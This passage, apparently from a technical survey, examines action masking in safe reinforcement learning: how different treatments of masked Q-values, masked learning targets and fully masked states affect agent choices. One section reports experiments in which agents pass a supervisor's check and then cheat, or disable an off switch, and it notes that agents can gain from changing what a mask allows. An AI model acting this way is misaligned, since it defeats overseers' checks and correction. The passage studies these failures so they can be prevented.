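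One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test tasks breaks the condition. In Media Streaming, an agent manages a buffer of data packets that must never run empty. At each of 40 steps, it chooses "fast", which adds a packet with probability 0.9 and gives a reward of −1, or "slow", which adds one with probability 0.1 and gives a reward of 0. Packets leave with probability 0.7. The appendices describe no adjustment to make the rewards non-negative. When the buffer is low enough for the mask to reject "slow", that action has a value of 0 while "fast" has a value of −1 or less, so the greedy proposal is the forbidden action.

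This does not make RECREG unsafe, because the zero affects only what the task policy proposes, and the backup policy replaces any proposal that fails the risk check. RECREG did well on Media Streaming, where the version that learns without a model of the environment had an average return of −21.7 and kept the buffer from emptying in 96.1 per cent of episodes, against a target of 96. The task is probably forgiving, because it has only two actions. Rejecting "slow" leaves just one alternative, and using "slow" whenever the check allows it sacrifices little reward. With more actions, the wrong values could reduce the reward a lot. Suppose actions A, B and C have Q-values of −2, −5 and −8. If the check keeps rejecting A, the backup policy may choose C because it is slightly safer than B, even though B is permitted and worth 3 points more.

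### Shifting the rewards

One repair is to add a constant to every reward, large enough that none is negative. This works in Media Streaming, where adding 1 makes "slow" worth 1 and "fast" worth 0. Every episode lasts 40 steps, so every total rises by 40, and a total of −21.7 becomes 18.3. The ranking of policies stays the same, and the rewards now meet the condition in Proposition 2.

The same repair can change the task when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, because the agent receives the constant more often in a longer episode. For the hospital robot, the constant must be 2 to bring the lowest reward up to zero. Reaching the ward then gives a reward of 12 and ends the episode, while an ordinary move gives 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot next to the ward gets 12 for delivering at once and 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 for wasting one move first, so it still delivers. With γ = 0.95,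 wasting a move first is worth 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4, so postponing the delivery is better at every step and the robot never delivers the medicine.

To keep the task unchanged, the designer must also count the added constant *c* for every step that would have followed the end of an episode. Every Q-value then rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), which is 20 for the robot with γ = 0.9.

It is simpler to leave the rewards unchanged and give masked actions a value below zero. If the lowest possible reward, r_min, is negative, no behaviour can have a return below r_min/(1 − γ), the discounted total from receiving r_min at every step forever. For the robot this is −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Replacing A's value with −20 turns (−2, −5, −8) into (−20, −5, −8), and greedy selection chooses B. The *LCRL* page in the documentation for MASA, the software library that Goodall and Belardinelli used, describes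 a learning method that assigns r_min/(1 − γ) to moves that cause a violation. Multiplying the Q-values by a mask of zeros and ones sets masked actions to zero, but any constant K works as long as the best permitted value is always above K.

The lower bound applies to true values, but an agent compares estimates. A neural network can output −25 for a permitted action whose true value cannot be below −20. Limiting the network's outputs to the possible range removes most of this problem, but ties at −20 remain possible.

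### Small multipliers

Some designers discourage masked actions instead of excluding them, for example by multiplying their Q-values by a factor *g* between 0 and 1. Suppose actions A, B and C have Q-values (8, 5, 2) and A is masked. With *g* = 0.1, the values become (0.8, 5, 2), and greedy selection takes B. But if A's original value is 80, it becomes 8, and greedy selection takes A. For any positive *g*, greedy selection takes A once its original value exceeds 5/*g*.

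Csaba Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* calculates how large a reward has to be to overcome a multiplier in a small simulated world. In this world, an agent earns a reward for each step of its own task and must also bring water to people who ask for it. The agent earns 3 points for serving someone, and ignoring a request until its deadline passes is harmful. The multiplier applies to the whole value of the harmful option, including what the agent can earn afterwards.

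Balogh's Theorem 2 separates two cases. In the first, the agent gets a larger reward for its own task at every step. This also raises the value of serving the request, because the agent returns to its task afterwards. When the task reward r is very large, serving the request is worth about 14.5r, and ignoring it is worth about 15.5r before the multiplier *g* is applied. Ignoring the request, the harmful action, therefore becomes better only if *g* exceeds the ratio of these values, about 0.936. In the second case, the harmful action earns a single extra reward that doesn't raise the value of the alternative. A large enough extra reward then makes the harmful action better for any positive *g*. With a task reward of 1 per step, the extra reward must exceed 36 if *g* = 0.5, 3,391 if *g* = 0.01, and about 34 million if *g* is one in a million.

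Q-values in that world are positive. When they are negative, multiplying by a factor below 1 has the same fault as zeroing, because it moves the masked action's value toward zero and so raises it. If actions A, B and C have values of −5, −2 and −8 and A is masked, a factor of 0.1 raises A's value to −0.5, and the agent chooses A instead of B.

By Balogh's Proposition 1, a treatment guarantees that the agent chooses a permitted action if and only if every value a masked action could have after the treatment is lower than every value the best permitted action could have. A positive multiplier fails this test when Q-values have no upper limit, because a masked action's value can then be arbitrarily large. A multiplier of zero turns every masked value into 0, so the test only requires the best permitted value to always be above 0, which is the same condition as for zeroing.

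### The Safe Exploration Mask

In 2022, Xuan, Zhang and Lam proposed a more elaborate multiplicative method called the Safe Exploration Mask (SEM). According to Goodall and Belardinelli, SEM learns extra value functions that estimate how close the agent is to an unsafe state and how much control it has, then rescales the Q-values to suppress risky actions.

MASA's *SEM* describes the version that Goodall and Belardinelli tested. The program learns three tables at the same time. Q estimates the task reward, while D is trained on violations recorded as positive numbers and C on violations recorded as negative numbers. To choose an action, the program limits the entries of D and C to a fixed range, combines them into a weight, and multiplies the action preferences by this weight.

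The safety tables have their own discount factors, 0.95 for D and 0.999 for C in the experiments. A violation 20 steps away counts for 36 per cent of its full weight in D and 98 per cent in C, so D mainly reflects nearby danger and C reflects danger much further off.

SEM met the required safety level in one of nine tasks. It came close in two bridge-crossing tasks, with 92.7 per cent of episodes safe against a target of 95, and 97.3 against a target of 99. SEM clearly helped on the first bridge, where plain Q-learning was safe in only 36.8 per cent of episodes. In Mini Pacman, the agent avoided the ghost in 38.6 per cent of episodes with SEM and 39.6 per cent without it, so SEM didn't help there. On three versions of a grid world with forbidden squares or rules about them, no more than 2.5 per cent of episodes with SEM were safe. Goodall and Belardinelli ran SEM as a competitor to their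 own method, and SEM's inventors might have tuned it better.

Media Streaming was the task in which SEM met the target. The buffer never ran empty, but the return was −40 in every run, the lowest possible, because the agent chose "fast" at all 40 steps and received a reward of −1 each time. Shrinking the value of the risky action, "slow", toward zero cannot by itself explain this. Values in this task are never positive, so shrinking the value of "slow" would make the agent choose it more.

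A tie could explain it. MASA has no separate rule for a state in which the weights suppress every action. If both weights are zero, both products are zero, and the Q-values no longer affect the choice. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action in the list would then choose "fast" every time. Goodall and Belardinelli do not report the weights, so this is a guess.

### How large a penalty must be

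A penalty subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the Q-value of a masked action, so the sign of the Q-values makes no difference. In both (8, 5, 2) and (−2, −5, −8), the masked action A is 3 points better than B, so any penalty above 3 makes B the best choice. With *c* = 4, the values become (4, 5, 2) and (−6, −5, −8).

The designer has to choose *c* without knowing the gap in every state. If Q-values can lie anywhere between −M and M, Balogh proves that the penalty works in all cases if and only if c > 2M. The worst case is a masked action worth M when every permitted action is worth −M. With M = 8, the Q-values are (8, −8, −8), and three penalties give three different outcomes:

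- c = 15 gives (−7, −8, −8), and the agent takes A.
- c = 16 gives (−8, −8, −8), a tie.
- c = 17 gives (−9, −8, −8), and the agent takes a permitted action.

No fixed penalty is enough if the values have no limit. Balogh's simpler example compares a permitted option worth 3 with a harmful one. A penalty of 10 fails once the harmful option is worth more than 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once it is worth more than 1,003.

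Designers can often calculate M. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no discounted total exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. For the hospital robot, this gives M = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 and a penalty above 200. With γ = 0.99, M is 1,000 and the penalty must exceed 2,000. The penalty only has to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, so knowing more about the task can allow a smaller one. The robot earns the 10 points only once and can lose at most 20, so with γ = 0.9 any penalty above 30 is enough. As with the lower bound, this holds only if the estimated Q-values stay within the range of the true values.

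The discussion so far applies to a penalty that the program subtracts when it compares actions. A penalty in the reward works differently, because the agent has to learn its effect from experience, and that effect is proportional to the chance of a violation. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 more points of reward than the safe route before the penalty. If the shortcut raises the chance of a violation by 50 percentage points, a penalty above 6 makes the safe route better. If it raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, the penalty must exceed 300.

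*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest reward penalty that makes the best policy also the one least likely to end in an unsafe state. That penalty depends on the size of the environment and on how much the agent's choices change its chance of finishing safely. A designer may not know either in advance, but neither matters for a penalty that the program applies directly to a masked action's value.

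MASA's *Tabular Safe RL Baselines* includes a learner that subtracts a penalty, a multiple of the safety cost, from the reward. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments it met the safety target in four of nine tasks, while SEM met it in one. The penalty was 100 in Media Streaming and 10 in most of the other tasks. In the larger grid world, where each goal gives a reward of 1, between 5 and 12 per cent of episodes still contained a violation at the end of training. Some of these violations may have come from random exploration rather than too small a penalty.

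### Adding a bonus to permitted actions

Raising the Q-values of permitted actions by *b* has the same effect on greedy selection as lowering those of masked actions by *b*. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robotic Unloading from Visual Observations* (Giammarino, Giammarino and Pearce, 2023) raises the permitted values for a simulated industrial arm that unloads a stack of 42 parcels. The agent looks at a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and selects the pixel where the arm should pick, so it has 4,096 actions. A pick counts as safe if the arm can reach it, which a rule can check from the camera's depth data and the known limits of the workspace. The program adds 100 to the Q-value of every safe pick.

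Adding a bonus of 100 to the permitted actions changes the Q-values (8, 5, 2) to (8, 105, 102) and (−2, −5, −8) to (−2, 95, 92). B has the highest value in both cases. Like a penalty, the bonus must exceed the largest possible gap in Q-value between a masked action and the best permitted one.

Under the simpler reward scheme, each successful pick earns 1 and no reward is negative. With 42 steps and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 34.4, so a bonus of 100 is more than enough. The second scheme adds two points for each metre of height, to encourage the arm to start at the top. If every pick were at a height of one metre, the total could reach 103, and a bonus of 100 would no longer cover the worst case. In practice, the gap between action values within one state should be far smaller, since a bad pick loses only some of the remaining parcels. Giammarino and colleagues report that the best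 value of *b* depends on the reward function and on the network's initial weights, as one would expect if the spread of the estimates determines it.

Giammarino and colleagues trained the agent with and without the bonus under each reward scheme, using six random seeds for each combination. The bonus reduced attempts to pick parcels that were out of reach and increased the number of parcels unloaded. The best run used both the bonus and the height reward, and 99 per cent of its picks succeeded over three test episodes. Because the mask is an exact rule, labelling errors could not affect the test of the bonus. The bonus affects only the choice of action, and the networks train on unmodified values. If it entered the training targets, the agent would collect it again at every step, and the values would grow far beyond the range they chose it for.

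### Removing the action

Replacing the masked value with minus infinity gives (−∞, 5, 2) and (−∞, −5, −8), and B is the greedy choice in both. No permitted value can be lower than −∞, so the designer does not need to know the range of the rewards or the size of the estimates. Balogh also proves that −∞ is the only safe value for a masked action if the Q-values can be any real numbers and the program leaves the permitted ones unchanged.

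Other methods change the permitted values as well as the masked ones. Balogh gives an example based on the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A masked action gets the value σ(Q) and a permitted one gets 1 + σ(Q), so every permitted action ranks above every masked one. If the first of three actions is masked, the Q-values (8, 5, 2) become roughly (0.9997, 1.993, 1.881). This ordering holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding can break it on a computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a masked action with a Q-value of 20 and a permitted one with a Q-value of −20 tie because both results round to exactly 1.

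Balogh shows that a treatment selects the same actions as removal if it guarantees a permitted choice and applies the same increasing function to all the permitted values. A large enough penalty, the sigmoid version and −∞ are therefore interchangeable for greedy selection. They differ when the agent samples actions with probabilities that depend on their values. Softmax, a common method, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. Giammarino and colleagues choose most of their training actions this way. The table shows how often softmax would pick the masked action A.

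| Treatment | Chance of A from (8, 5, 2) | Chance of A from (−2, −5, −8) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 95% | 95% |
| Set A to zero | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Multiply A by 0.1 | 1.4% | 99.1% |
| Subtract 17 from A | 0.00008% | 0.00008% |
| Sigmoid version | 16% | 17% |
| Add 100 to B and C | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Set A to −∞ | 0 | 0 |

With zeroing, the greedy choice in the positive case is B, but an agent that samples its actions would take the forbidden one about once in 160 decisions. The sigmoid version never fails under greedy selection but is among the worst under sampling, because it squeezes all the values close together.

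Minus infinity needs some care in code. If a program calculates m · Q + (1 − m) · (−∞), where m is the label, every permitted action gets an undefined value, because 1 − m is 0 and computers treat zero times infinity as undefined. The program should instead check the label and substitute −∞ only where it is 0. It should do this in a temporary copy of the Q-values, because shifting a stored −∞ part of the way towards a finite target still leaves −∞. Collecting the permitted actions in a list and taking the maximum over that list, as in the original definition of masked greedy selection, avoids both problems. Either method requires at least one permitted action.

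## How masking changes what the agent learns

A mask affects an agent's value estimates as well as its behaviour, because the agent learns from the actions it takes and Q-learning estimates each action's value from the values of the actions that can follow it. A program can apply the mask during exploration, during greedy choice, and to the maximum inside the Bellman target. Masking exploration and greedy choice is enough to stop the agent from executing a masked action. But if the program leaves the mask out of the target, the agent overestimates any state in which the mask rejects the best action.

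### Masking the maximum inside the target

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the error with a small decision tree. The agent first chooses between two branches. The lower branch ends with a reward of 2. The upper branch leads to a second choice, between a path through an unsafe state that ends with a reward of 3 and a safe path that ends with a reward of 1. No other move earns a reward, and discounting doesn't affect the argument.

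| Where the mask acts | Value of upper branch | Value of lower branch | First choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 2 | Upper | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Choice only | 3 | 2 | Upper | 1 |
| Choice and target | 1 | 2 | Lower | 2 |

An agent that masks only its choices takes the upper branch because the unmasked maximum there is 3. When it arrives, the mask rejects the path to that reward and the agent has to settle for 1. The remedy is to use

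r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′ in A_safe(s′),

as the target. The upper branch is then worth 1, and the agent takes the lower one. The program now needs the safe action set of the next state for every recorded move it trains on. If engineers retrain a learned mask, those sets change, so the program should recompute them instead of storing them with the data.

Masking the target can also speed up learning. Kalweit and colleagues added up to ten tempting but unsafe branches to the tree and compared the masked target with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The masked version needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one unsafe branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten, because it did not have to learn to avoid each one.

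They then tested the method on a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The car could keep its lane or move left or right, and it earned more reward the closer it drove to its desired speed. The mask enforced safe gaps, a keep-right rule and a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded moves. In ten training runs, the agent that masked only its choices never changed lane. The agent with the masked target drove fast and obeyed every rule at every step.

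In *GUARDIAN*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of masking the targets more cleanly. Their agent learns Atari games from a mixture of recorded and new play. It may propose any action, and a safety component called the Guardian executes the nearest permitted one. The targets also count only permitted next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each. Removing only the mask on the targets lowered scores in all six games, by between 13 per cent (Crazy Climber) and 33 per cent (Amidar). In Breakout and Qbert, the agent with unmasked targets scored slightly lower than one with no Guardian (416 against 434 in Breakout), although a gap that small may be chance. A fixed rule decided which actions were permitted, so the experiment does not test how well masked targets work when the mask is wrong.

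The flight controller in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* also applies the mask when computing its learning targets, so that the values of forbidden actions don't inflate the values of earlier actions.

### When the next state is fully masked

The masked target is undefined if the mask rejects every action in the next state, because there is nothing to take the maximum over. Kalweit and colleagues avoid this because driving straight always counts as safe, and the safety rule overrides the other rules when they conflict. Cai and colleagues prove that their masked updates converge, but the proof takes a maximum over the permitted actions, so it needs at least one in every state. A learned mask may reject every action, so the designer has to choose a value V for the fully masked state.

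Suppose the hospital robot gets a reward of −1 for a move that takes it into a state where every action is masked. With γ = 0.9, the target for that move is −1 + 0.9V, where V is the value used for that state. The highest Q-value in that state, ignoring the mask, is 9. The backup plan, stopping and waiting for a porter to clear the way, has a value of 2. The robot could avoid the state by taking a detour with a value of 4.

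| Value used for the fully masked state | V | Target for entering | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked maximum | 9 | 7.1 | Enters |
| Backup plan's value | 2 | 0.8 | Detour |
| Terminal value of 0 | 0 | −1 | Detour |
| Terminal value of −20 | −20 | −19 | Detour |

The unmasked maximum repeats the mistake from the decision tree. It includes 9 points that the robot can collect only by taking an action the mask has rejected. This value is accurate only if the robot will ignore the mask in that state, and in that case training on the target steers the robot towards states where it ignores the mask.

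A terminal value treats the fully masked state as the end of the episode. The usual choice is zero, which Goodall and Belardinelli's operator produces automatically. Like zeroing a masked Q-value, this works badly when rewards are negative. Far from the ward, the detour might be worth −3 and the backup plan −6. With a terminal value of 0, the target for entering the fully masked state is −1 because it leaves out the negative rewards that follow, so the robot goes in. With the backup plan's value, the target is −6.4, and the robot takes the detour.

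Using the lowest possible return, −20 for this robot, removes that attraction but can make the agent very cautious. Suppose a move has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a fully masked state and otherwise leads to a state worth 8. The move's target is 5.7 with the backup plan's value and 3.7 with −20, so only the robot using −20 prefers the detour worth 4. That caution is useful if the fully masked state is a dead end, but if the mask has rejected every action by mistake, the agent avoids a harmless area and collects less of the data that would expose the error.

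The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that a shielded agent's value function learn from the action the system executes, not only from the unsafe action the agent proposed. Likewise, V should be the value of what the system will actually do. If a backup plan takes over, the designer can treat it as an extra action that exists only in fully masked states and learn its Q-value from the times it runs. But the robot's reward has no term for collisions, so this value doesn't reflect the risk that the backup plan fails. A designer who wants the agent to avoid fully masked states for safety has to subtract a separate penalty.

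### Masked actions keep untrained values

If the mask applies during exploration, the agent never tries a masked action, so it never receives a reward that would correct that action's Q-value. When Q-values are stored in a table, the masked action's value stays where it started. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) trained agents using only safe moves on a 16-square grid of ice with holes in it, and the values of the unsafe moves remained at their initial 0. With a neural network, the values of masked actions are less predictable. Actions share most of the network's weights, so training on permitted actions also changes the values of masked ones, with no data to keep them accurate.

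Those values can be far too high. Suppose the network gives a masked action a value of 12 in a state where the best permitted action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, an unmasked target for the preceding move is 6.3 points too high, and the error one step further back is 5.7. A masked target excludes the 12, which is a second reason to use one. The wrong value remains in the network, however, and matters again if the mask later permits the action or if a fallback has to choose among masked actions.

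Lim and colleagues reduce the problem without a mask in the target. They start from a cautious policy that is known to stay in safe states, and weight each next action by the probability π(a′|s′) that this policy would take it:

target = r + γ · λ · ln Σ π(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ).

A small adjustment gives even untried actions a positive probability, and λ sets how strongly the cautious policy influences the result. If that policy takes the permitted action 95 per cent of the time and the untried one 5 per cent, their values of 5 and 12 combine to about 5.5 with λ = 10 but to 9.0 with λ = 1, so the protection weakens as λ falls. In a pole-balancing task with two actions, the method learned to balance perfectly, while most of its competitors failed or learned erratically. It did worse with continuous actions when Lim and colleagues had to estimate the cautious policy from recordings.

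### Learning from rejected actions

An agent can also learn from actions that the system refuses to carry out, as in the many machines where a controller blocks a dangerous command and nothing happens. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) explain in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* why ordinary Q-learning gains so little from these refusals. The agent receives a reward of 0 and stays in state *s*, so the target for the rejected action is γ times the highest value in that state. If the best action is worth 5 and γ = 0.99, the rejected action's value settles at 4.95. A neural network can hardly distinguish values this close, so the agent keeps trying the blocked command.

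Seurin and colleagues add a "frontier loss" to training that pushes the value of every rejected action at least a margin *m* below the value of every valid one. If the valid actions have values of 5 and 2 and the margin is 0.1, the loss pushes a rejected action's value from 4.95 down to 1.9. The agent needs to know which actions are valid, so a second network learns to predict this from the actions the system has accepted or rejected.

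They tested the method in a maze where only 3 of 15 commands worked in any given room. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit about 20 per cent of the time and kept repeating forbidden commands. With the frontier loss, the agent tried them less often and learned a nearly optimal route. The second network's mistakes early in training did little harm, because a low value discourages an action without removing it. But the lowered value only ranks an action below the valid ones and no longer estimates future reward, so a designer cannot use it to judge which of two rejected actions would earn more.

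### Masks in policy gradient methods

Agents that learn action probabilities directly also leave masked actions untrained. In a policy gradient method, a network gives each action a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training raises the scores of actions that led to high rewards. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four equally likely actions. If the agent takes the first and earns a reward of 1, the update changes the four scores in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask excludes the third action, the proportions become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's score does not change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this masked update uses the correct gradient for the policy with the mask applied.

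Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources, on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. The mask ruled out commands to units that did not exist or did not belong to the player. Masked agents reached the target score of 40 on every map. Agents that were penalized for invalid commands reached 40 on the smallest map with the best penalty, but never averaged more than 1 on the larger maps. Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from the trained agents.

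| Map | Score with mask | Score after removing it | Commands to invalid units per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasted at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps the agents wasted most of their turns. They had learned to choose among valid commands but not to recognize invalid ones. An invalid command only wastes a turn in this game, but an agent with the same gap could do serious harm if someone switched off a mask that had been blocking unsafe actions.

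Huang and Ontañón also tried applying the mask when the agent chose an action but computing the update from the unmasked probabilities. Scores stayed high, and on the smallest map the agent crossed to the other side to harvest more. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map the agent took 49 per cent of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18 per cent for proper masking. As in Q-learning, training works best when the update uses the same mask as the choice of action.

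### Valid actions that unmasked training suppresses

Training without a mask can teach an agent to avoid actions it will need later. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to weights shared across states. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. Descending does nothing in the corridor, so each update there lowers that action's score. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways, the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has reached it. By the time the agent arrives, it almost never tries to descend.

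For a simplified network with *n* actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that when the agent reaches a state where it needs a particular action, the probability of choosing that action is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total suppression from all earlier updates. Craftax, one of their test games, has 43 actions, so "descend" starts with a probability of about 0.023, and the bound is below 0.0001 once K reaches 5.5. In the experiment, the measured probability without a mask fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1 at staircases.

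The proof assumes that an invalid action always earns less reward than the best valid one, but unsafe shortcuts often earn more. Unmasked training would therefore make the hospital robot more likely to drive past an opening lift.

Masking prevents the suppression, but the agent then has no reason to learn where an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add a classifier that shares the agent's network and learns to predict the true mask during training. Some labels matter more than others, so they weight each one by how much the agent's action probabilities would change if the classifier got it wrong. They call this KL-balanced training. After training, they replaced the true mask with the classifier's predictions. These are the average Craftax scores for their largest network:

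| Training | Score with true mask | Score with learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, emphasis on hard labels | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, KL-balanced | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Replacing the true mask lowered the best agent's score by 11 per cent, to 43.2. Zabounidis and colleagues put the loss at 2 per cent, but they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without any mask. The scores of two simpler networks fell less, from 28.7 to 28.6 and from 38.1 to 36.4.

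The mask-only agents' performance collapsed, whereas Huang and Ontañón's agents kept part of their skill. One likely reason is that the mask in the strategy game covered only which unit to command and which to attack, so those agents still had to learn which other choices were valid.

The classifier's predictions were about 99 per cent accurate, but with 43 actions to label, that means roughly one wrong label every two or three steps. Most of these errors are on actions the agent would not have chosen anyway, and the weighting encourages this. Errors matter more in a safety mask, because greedy selection tends to pick unsafe actions that the mask has missed if they have high values. The method also needs the true mask throughout training, so it suits a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building, but not a task in which nobody can compute the correct labels.

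### Whether the agent works around the mask

An agent whose actions are sometimes blocked may learn to behave as if nothing were blocking them, or it may learn to avoid the blocking. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that which behavior it learns depends on the learning algorithm. They study environments where the executed action can differ from the one the policy selects, as it can with a mask.

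Ordinary Q-learning ignores the modification. Its target uses the maximum value over all next actions, regardless of which one the system executes, so it converges to the values actions would have without interference. The convergence proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict mask prevents. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of one next action instead of the maximum. If that is the action the system executed, Sarsa accounts for future interference but not for interference with the current choice. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, account for both.

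Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that an agent could complete properly or cheat on by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The agent first chose whether to work in a simulation, where completing the task properly earned 0 and cheating earned 1, or in reality, where they earned 2 and 3. Before each real attempt, a supervisor checked what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborted the attempt and the agent received a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each method gave the same result.

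| Method | Chosen setting | In the simulation | In reality | Reward in chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Cheats | 3 |

Q-learning got the least reward, but its cheating was easy to see. Evolution strategies found a policy that passed the check and then cheated where doing so brought the most reward.

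Masking the Bellman target makes Q-learning behave more like Sarsa with executed actions, because the values of earlier moves now depend on what the mask will allow later. That is how the agent in the decision tree earned 2 instead of 1. The same dependence can cause trouble if the agent can influence the mask. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. The Q-learning agent left the switch alone, while agents trained with the other two methods disabled it. In a third test, drinking whisky made the agent's later moves erratic. The Q-learning agent drank it, but agents trained with methods that accounted for future interference did not.

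A masked target works well when the labels depend on physical danger the agent should avoid. It is riskier when they depend on something the agent can change, such as what a camera sees or whether a supervisor is present, because the agent then gains from reaching states where the mask allows more actions. An unmasked target removes this incentive, but the agent earns less reward and the target may use value estimates that were never trained.

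Some systems correct an unsafe action after the agent proposes it, instead of masking it in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train such a system for continuous control. One treats the correction as part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of the action it proposed. The other treats it as part of the policy, so the agent learns the value of the corrected action. The paper proves that the best achievable values are the same in both, but learning can stall in either. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which proposal was closer to being safe.

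In four simulated tasks, an algorithm with a deterministic policy usually did better when the correction was treated as part of the environment rather than part of the policy. The two designs were equivalent for an algorithm that samples its actions and learns only the values of states. Penalising each proposed action by its squared distance from the corrected action often helped, and with a suitable remedy of this kind, the policy design matched or beat the environment design. The same problem appears with a finite set of actions when one backup action replaces every rejected proposal, because the agent then learns the backup's value for all the rejected actions. An agent with a mask avoids this problem as long as some action remains available, because the system always executes the action it chooses.

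## Why every action can end up masked

When the mask rejects every action, the outcome depends on how the programmer wrote the selection step, and several common versions return an action without any warning.

### What the program does with an empty set

Suppose the hospital robot is at the opening lift again, and this time the mask rejects all four moves. The program stores the moves in the order north, south, east, west, and their Q-values are 7.0, 6.2, 8.0 and 4.6.

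| How the program applies the mask | Values it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by the labels | 0, 0, 0, 0 | North, the first in the list |
| Replaces masked values with −∞ | −∞, −∞, −∞, −∞ | North, the first in the list |
| Replaces with −∞, then applies softmax | Undefined | An error or invalid probabilities |
| Subtracts 1,000 | −993.0, −993.8, −992.0, −995.4 | East, the highest Q-value |
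| Subtracts 100 million, in 32-bit arithmetic | −99,999,992 four times | North, the first in the list |
| Adds 100 to permitted actions | 7.0, 6.2, 8.0, 4.6 | East, the highest Q-value |

If the mask sets all four moves to zero or minus infinity, they tie, and the robot goes north only because north comes first in the list. If the programmer had listed east first, the robot would drive past the lift every time.

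When every action's score is set to −∞, softmax computes each probability as 0 divided by 0, because e to the power of −∞ is 0. Computers record the result as "not a number" (NaN). Some programs then stop with an error, which exposes the problem. In others, the NaN can enter the next training update and spread through the network's weights.

Subtracting 1,000 from every value leaves their order unchanged, so the robot goes east, as it would without a mask. The same happens when a program adds a bonus to permitted actions, because no action is permitted. A larger penalty can change the choice because of rounding. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so all four penalised values round to −99,999,992. They tie, and the robot goes north.

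Nobody chose these outcomes as the right response to an emergency. A program can avoid them by checking whether the safe action set is empty before selecting an action, and using a separate rule if it is.

### A dead end, a strict threshold or false alarms

Three situations can produce the same four zeros. The robot may be in a dead end, its moves may carry different risks that all exceed the threshold, or the mask may have rejected safe moves by mistake. This table gives hypothetical figures for a threshold of 10 per cent.

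| Situation | True risk of the four moves | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 97%, 99%, 98%, 99% |
| Every move above the threshold | 12%, 15%, 20%, 31% | 12%, 15%, 20%, 31% |
| False alarms | 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% | 35%, 40%, 38%, 36% |

In the dead end, no action can prevent the violation, although one may make it less severe. When the actions carry different risks, choosing the least risky action reduces the risk from 31 to 12 per cent. When all four actions have been wrongly labelled unsafe, the robot could carry on as normal, and an emergency stop would only block the corridor.

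The labels cannot distinguish these cases because every label is 0. The predicted risks help somewhat, but a network can also assign a 97 per cent risk to a harmless move, so high scores do not prove the robot is in a dead end.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is impossible to compute a formal shield if no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible. Lowering them makes sense when the threshold is too strict for the situation, but in a dead end it only changes which actions are labelled safe, without changing what happens to the robot.

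### When false alarms coincide

Suppose a state has five safe actions and the mask wrongly rejects each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the mask rejects all five with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 decisions. If the errors always coincide, it rejects all five once in ten decisions. A controller that decides every three minutes, like the one Liu and colleagues built for insulin, would lose all five safe actions about once every seven months in the first case and 48 times a day in the second.

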